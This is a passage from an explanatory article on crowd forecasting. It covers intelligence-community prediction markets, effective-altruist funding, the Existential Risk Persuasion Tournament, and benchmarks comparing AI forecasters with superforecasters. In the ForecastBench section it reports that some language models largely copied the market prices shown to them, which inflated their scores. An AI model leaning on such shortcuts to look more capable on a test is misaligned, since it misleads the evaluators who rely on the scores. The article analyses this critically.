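The agencies usually express probabilities in words, which also leaves little room for a crowd's numerical forecast. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets their analytic standards, lets "likely" cover anything from 55% to 80%, so a market's forecast could rise from 57% to 78% without changing the word in a report. Samotin and colleagues point to research showing that finer differences, such as 30% against 35%, carry information. Perry World House (2022), a policy center at the University of Pennsylvania, recommended making numerical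 probabilities part of analysts' standard methods. The center's working group helped shape the interview study, so its recommendation isn't independent support.

Many interviewees thought a senior customer could overcome many of these obstacles. Analysts would have a reason to use the crowd's forecasts if an undersecretary asked to see them or if they appeared in the President's Daily Brief. Samotin and colleagues conclude that lack of interest at the top was the most fundamental obstacle. They may be right, but they mainly asked how to turn new forecasting projects into permanent programs, which was likely to draw answers about sponsors and budgets. Most interviewees also already had links to forecasting projects. People who had looked at the forecasts and found them useless would probably have given different reasons.

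The comparison with Britain suggests that which office owns a platform matters at least as much. Two interviewees said that no US agency has the job of introducing analytic tools across the intelligence community. Britain gave its platform to an office with responsibilities across departments, and it was still growing after the American market closed.

Another possible solution is to require analysts to use the forecasts. Sixty percent of interviewees favored making analysts mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Opponents feared that analysts would treat this as a formality, though an explanation would be harder to fake than a mention of the forecast.

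### Does one probability help anyone decide?

One official told Samotin and colleagues that most high-stakes choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Another said that forecasting tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful", because their designers chose questions that were easy to measure.

The first complaint is sometimes correct, depending on how much an action costs and how much damage it would prevent. Suppose closing an embassy for a month costs $1 million and would prevent $10 million of damage if an attack came. Closing it is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 10%, so forecasts of 20% and 40% lead to the same decision. If closing it would prevent only $3 million of damage, the threshold is about 33% and the two forecasts lead to opposite decisions. Better accuracy is valuable when it could move a forecast across the threshold.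 This is a good reason to start from the decision when writing a question. One interviewee suggested letting the National Security Council's requests guide what the crowd forecasts.

The second complaint needs a different answer, because officials' concerns are often too broad for one question. Sets of linked questions can help. In December 2020 Foretell, the platform that RAND later took over, asked its forecasters how much of the 2021 revenue of the five largest makers of chipmaking equipment would come from China. Related questions covered American exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and Chinese imports of both. Together they could show whether China's chip industry was separating from its foreign suppliers, which no single trade figure could show.

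That example also shows the drawbacks of this approach. The revenue question received 84 forecasts from 63 people, so few of them can have updated their forecasts much, and the answer came more than a year after forecasting closed. Somebody also has to decide in advance which combination of answers would count as separation, and scoring the individual forecasts doesn't test that judgment.

Conditional forecasts are closer to what an official wants because they compare the chance of an event under different policies, but they are easy to misread. Suppose forecasters put the chance of a blockade of Taiwan at 12% if Washington sells the island a new missile system and at 6% if it doesn't. The sale appears to double the risk. Now suppose that half of all years are tense, that a blockade has a 15% chance in a tense year and 3% in a calm one, and that Washington makes the sale in 75% of tense years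 and 25% of calm ones. Those figures produce the same 12% and 6%, even though the sale has no effect. The forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, but it would be wrong to conclude that the sale raises the risk. Asking separately about tense and calm years would fix this example, but real cases have many such hidden factors. Also, only one of the two forecasts can be scored, because Washington either makes the sale or doesn't.

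Publishing forecasters' reasons is probably the most practical reply. One interviewee said officials struggled to interpret a probability without the logic behind it, which neither the classified market nor ACE had summarized systematically. Reasons can show an official what evidence would change the forecast, and they may reveal a threat or an option that the question left out. A persuasive explanation can accompany a poor forecast, so the reasons still need checking against accuracy scores. RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* describes a RAND contest in which the forecaster with the top accuracy score from May through September did not write September's best rationale.

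### What is still running in 2026

The RAND Forecasting Initiative has closed, and its site is now a read-only archive that gives no date or reason for the closure. Over seven seasons, 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts and wrote 183,752 explanations. Before the initiative closed, the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* urged an incoming US administration to have the Director of National Intelligence's office take up crowd forecasting again, and named the initiative as a possible host for a new government pilot. In *Intelligence After Next*, a paper from the government-funded research organization MITRE, Stratman, Patel and Scannell also call on intelligence agencies to adopt a large crowd forecasting platform.

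Cosmic Bazaar is the government platform most likely to still be in use. In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) advertised for a supplier of ready-made crowd forecasting software for "high priority questions". The notice was an early approach to the market and doesn't prove that anyone won a contract, but it shows that the British government still wanted such a system four years after Cosmic Bazaar opened.

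In the United States, the argument has moved toward fitting forecasts into the methods analysts already use. The RAND paper *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), written for government analysts and managers, proposes adding probability forecasts to scenario planning and to the work of "red teams", which challenge a plan from an opponent's point of view. Agencies may accept this more readily than a public ranking of their analysts, but they could also more easily adopt it in name only, without scoring the forecasts.

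## Rationalists, effective altruists and the comparison with AI forecasters

Rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities, took up the tournament's findings more eagerly than most government agencies did. Rationalists gather mainly on websites such as LessWrong and try to reason more accurately, often by putting probabilities on their beliefs. Effective altruists look for the ways to spend money and time that do the most good, and many worry about disasters that could end humanity. They later helped pay for research comparing superforecasters with AI.

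### Reading the research, then paying for more

Some members had competed in ACE, and others studied the results. Kokotajlo wrote his 2019 review for AI Impacts, a research group that tries to anticipate how AI will develop. At the time he wanted people to use the outside view much more. Two years later he argued that the community should drop the phrase because people were applying it to so many kinds of argument. The Arb review, which challenged the claim about intelligence analysts, came from the same circles.

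Many members practice forecasting on Metaculus, a public website that scores users' forecasts on subjects from elections to space travel. Metaculus also has a group of "Pro Forecasters" with strong records.

Much of the research money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to effective altruism that is now called Coefficient Giving. It supported planning work by Tetlock in October 2021. It then gave about $6.3 million over three years to the Forecasting Research Institute, where he was chief scientist, according to the grant text copied by Longterm Wiki. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute* lists a second award of $10.08 million over three years, made in February 2025. Open Philanthropy also gave $100,000 for work on a benchmark of how well language models forecast. It funded Metaculus and the University of Maryland laboratory that once ran INFER, and later made forecasting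 a separate grant area.

In February 2026 the funder announced, in an update to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, that it was winding down that program, its Forecasting Fund. It was still considering applications for projects that use AI to improve forecasting and reasoning, but expected to fund fewer of them than planned. Grants already made may continue, and the institute's 2025 award should last until early 2028 if the money arrives on schedule.

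### The extinction tournament

Effective altruists especially wanted forecasts of existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival. These forecasts are the hardest to check, because nobody would be left to score a correct prediction of extinction. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a proposal hosted by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called for "a new generation of forecasting tournaments" that would still score people on short-term questions but also ask them about these risks.

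The first big attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June through October 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes its two groups, superforecasters and experts in fields related to the risks. The 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast alone at first, then in teams from their own group, and finally in mixed teams. They earned rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

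The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert gave 3%, and months of argument hardly narrowed the gap.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. They covered AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. It found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both were well ahead of educated members of the public. Both groups had overestimated progress in climate technology and underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts had given 8.6%, but AI did reach it. On the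 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better, those forecasts score 1.91 and 1.67, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.5.

The experts were less wrong about the Olympiad, but one question isn't enough to show which group to trust about 2100, and the groups were equally accurate on the other near-term questions. It's also unclear how much a mistake about the speed of AI should change an estimate of extinction. Suppose one superforecaster reached 0.38% by giving dangerously powerful AI a 76% chance of existing by 2100, and a 0.5% chance of killing everyone if it did. If such AI became certain, this forecaster's estimate would rise only to 0.5%. Another might have reached 0.38% from a 4% chance of such AI and a 9.5% chance of extinction if it came, and that estimate would rise to 9.5%. The Olympiad result should therefore matter much more to the second forecaster than to the first.

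### ForecastBench

In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, and its results have been closer to Cowen's prediction.

ForecastBench has a new set of 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics and Wikipedia. One was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later. The other half are "market" questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites. An example is whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by a given date. The two halves count equally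 toward the score. Because different forecasters answer different questions, the institute adjusts scores for difficulty. For market questions, it does so by comparing each forecast's error with the market's.

In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025), Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The older GPT-4 scored 0.131. Lower is better on this 0-to-1 scale, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Extending the trend in a straight line, they expected AI to match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

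Superforecasters expected to stay ahead for longer. Their median date for AI beating the benchmark was 2028 in a survey the institute published in February 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Experts said 2030 and the public said 2033.

In July 2026 the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the contest between human and AI forecasters was nearly over, and that even some top superforecasters doubted they could still beat the AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute responded within weeks with *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which reported that several systems were now statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best of these, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into parts, searches for recent information, collects forecasts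 from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

The institute's test gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear by chance about 41% of the time. The p-values for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. A high p-value can mean that two forecasters are equally good or that there are too few questions to tell them apart. The institute says only that parity is likely.

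Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that by the autumn the best AI system scored 68.8 and the superforecasters 68.9. On this newer scale, perfect foresight scores 100 and always saying 50% scores 50, so both results are much better than guessing but far from perfect. Harford points out that someone who gave a 68.9% chance to each of a list of events that all happened would score 68.9.

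### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment Inc replied later in July with *Not So Fast*. The company sells superforecasters' work, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but outsiders can check its objections. It argues that the human scores date from a single round in July 2024, that the superforecasters in that round worked largely alone, and that AI systems may be copying market prices.

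The age of the human scores makes them imprecise more than unfair. In *The Copier Line*, forum user Dominus (2026) reanalyzed the public data. Thirty-nine superforecasters had forecast once, and they beat the market by 0.017 Brier points on the only 57 market questions that had been resolved. The true margin could plausibly be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.035. Dominus also checked whether the 2024 questions happened to favor or disadvantage the humans and found almost no effect. Old forecasts cannot show how well superforecasters would do in 2026, when many of them use AI for research.

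The complaint about teams accurately describes what Good Judgment's clients buy. The human score on ForecastBench is the median of the 39 forecasts, so it benefits somewhat from aggregation but not from discussion or from updating as news arrives, both of which helped a great deal in ACE. However, the AI systems also forecast each market question only once. ForecastBench is a reasonable way to compare single forecasts, but it can't show whether AI would beat a superforecaster team that spent three months on a question.

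Copying was a real problem in 2025. ForecastBench shows forecasters a market price about ten days old, and Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus worked out what pure copying would earn. These are scores on market questions in August 2026, on the scale where higher is better:

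| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's basic models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's basic models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Ordinary models depend almost entirely on the market price, and they would do better if they just repeated it. Three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no higher than someone copying the price shown. But copying can't account for Cassi's score, even if Cassi looked up the latest price. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that a market's 36% seemed "about right".

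Luck could still account for some of Cassi's lead over the market. ForecastBench had tested 527 entries, and the best of so many will usually look better than it is. After Dominus corrected for this, no entry convincingly beat the due-date price. Dominus argues that Cassi deserves a separate test because the institute had named it beforehand, but the institute named it because it ranked first on much of the same data.

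Good Judgment also objects to ForecastBench's questions. The company's clients ask about new geopolitical risks with little data behind them, while the benchmark's market questions have included whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. Dominus's figures give the objection some support. Half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, which left forecasters little room to show skill.

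The company's preferred evidence is a *Financial Times* test on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The newspaper compared forecasts by an AI system, the market and the superforecasters for meetings from November 2024 onward, with controls to stop the AI from using information from after each meeting. The AI did about as well as the market, and its explanations show that it "relied heavily on market-based trackers". The superforecasters did better than both, adding to their earlier record on interest rates.

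Before the September 2025 meeting, for instance, they held at 100% for a cut while the market stayed in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%. The Fed cut rates, but the gain from such confidence is small. A forecast of 92% would have scored 0.013 on the 0-to-2 scale, against 0 for certainty, and certainty would have scored 2, the worst possible, if the Fed had not cut. The period also included only about a dozen meetings.

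Good Judgment argues that an AI anchored to market prices will repeat the market's mistakes. That is a fair criticism of the system the newspaper tested, but Cassi's results on ForecastBench suggest that some other systems can improve on market prices.

### People against bots on the same questions

Metaculus runs contests that avoid several of these problems. In its FutureEval series, people and bots answer the same new questions during the same season, and the bots can't see the people's forecasts. A team of ten Pro Forecasters competes against a team of the ten best bots. Metaculus picks the bots by their results on questions that the pros don't answer, so it isn't choosing winners with hindsight.

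The score compares the probabilities that the teams gave to what actually happened. For a yes-or-no question, the pros' lead is 100 × ln(pros' probability ÷ bots' probability). If the pros gave the correct answer 60% and the bots gave it 49%, the pros lead by about 20 points. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average lead in each season:

| Season | Pros' average lead | Statistically significant? |
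|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

A lead of 0.26 points is like giving the right answer a probability of 60% when the bots give it 59.8%. In its July reply, Good Judgment had pointed out that Metaculus's pros were winning "by a large margin", which was accurate based on the results published by then. In September, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) showed that the large margin had disappeared in the spring contest.

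The teams may still differ a little. In the spring they had 99 questions in common, and Metaculus put the plausible range for the gap between them at anywhere from a 4.87-point lead for the pros to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. The pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. Individual pros also did better against the bots than the team scores suggest. Nine of the ten beat every individual bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

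Adding more bots made the bot team worse. A team of the ten best bots almost matched the professional forecasters in the summer, but a team of all 274 finished 12.08 points behind them. ACE also got better results by selecting its most accurate forecasters, and selection seems to help with bots too.

These contests address the complaint about old human scores and make copying much harder. They don't address the complaint about teams, because Metaculus takes a median or average of the pros' forecasts, and most of its questions close within a few months. The pros are also a different group from Good Judgment's superforecasters, though Metaculus chose them for similar reasons.

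On August 20, 2026, specialized AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to everyone. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. De Neufville (2026) withdrew that claim in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, though he now works with an AI forecasting company and considers the Cup closer to an exhibition than a strict test. He used to think that AI lacked the judgment people get from experience. He now suspects that people often rely on judgment because they don't have time for the full analysis, which an AI can do in half an hour.

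General-purpose models with simple instructions are further behind. Metaculus's own bot came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, but most people in the Cup answer only some of the questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of them, Metaculus's *AI forecasting in 2026* also ranks the bot 33rd, a little below the middle.

The Forecasting Research Institute planned another direct comparison with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should be more conclusive. It also planned questions that ask for a range of values instead of a yes or no. By early December, it had published no results from the new round.

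### Conditional questions and the future of AI

Most of these tests use ordinary questions about whether something will happen, not the conditional ones that policymakers often need. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers Alexander spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

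AI could eventually have an advantage here because it can answer so many questions. The earlier example of a Taiwan blockade had one hidden factor, whether the year was tense or calm. Ten such yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team but manageable for software. The institute is testing this approach with Freeciv, a free strategy game modeled on Civilization. Unlike a real blockade, a saved game can be reloaded, so researchers can change a single decision and see what difference it makes.

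AI progress is another weak spot, and it matters a lot to effective altruists deciding how to spend money on AI safety. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it year after year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did so by November. One such miss would not be worrying by itself, but the forecasters in the 2022 tournament had also underestimated AI progress. Some of the experts Alexander consulted don't think there is a special problem with forecasting AI, but if there is, it seems to affect AI forecasters as well as human ones.
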